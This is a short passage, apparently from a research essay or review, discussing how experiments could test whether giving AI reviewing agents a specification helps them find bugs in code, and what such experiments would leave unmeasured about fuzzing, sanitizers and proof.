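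Momeu and Sen come closer to a controlled comparison, because they gave agents different guidance for auditing the same library. But they varied only how the agents reviewed the code. Zietsman calls for an experiment with naturally occurring bugs and unrelated models, with a specification given to only some reviewers. That would properly test the central claim of *The Specification as Quality Gate*, but it wouldn't show how much fuzzing, sanitizers or proof add to either kind of review.
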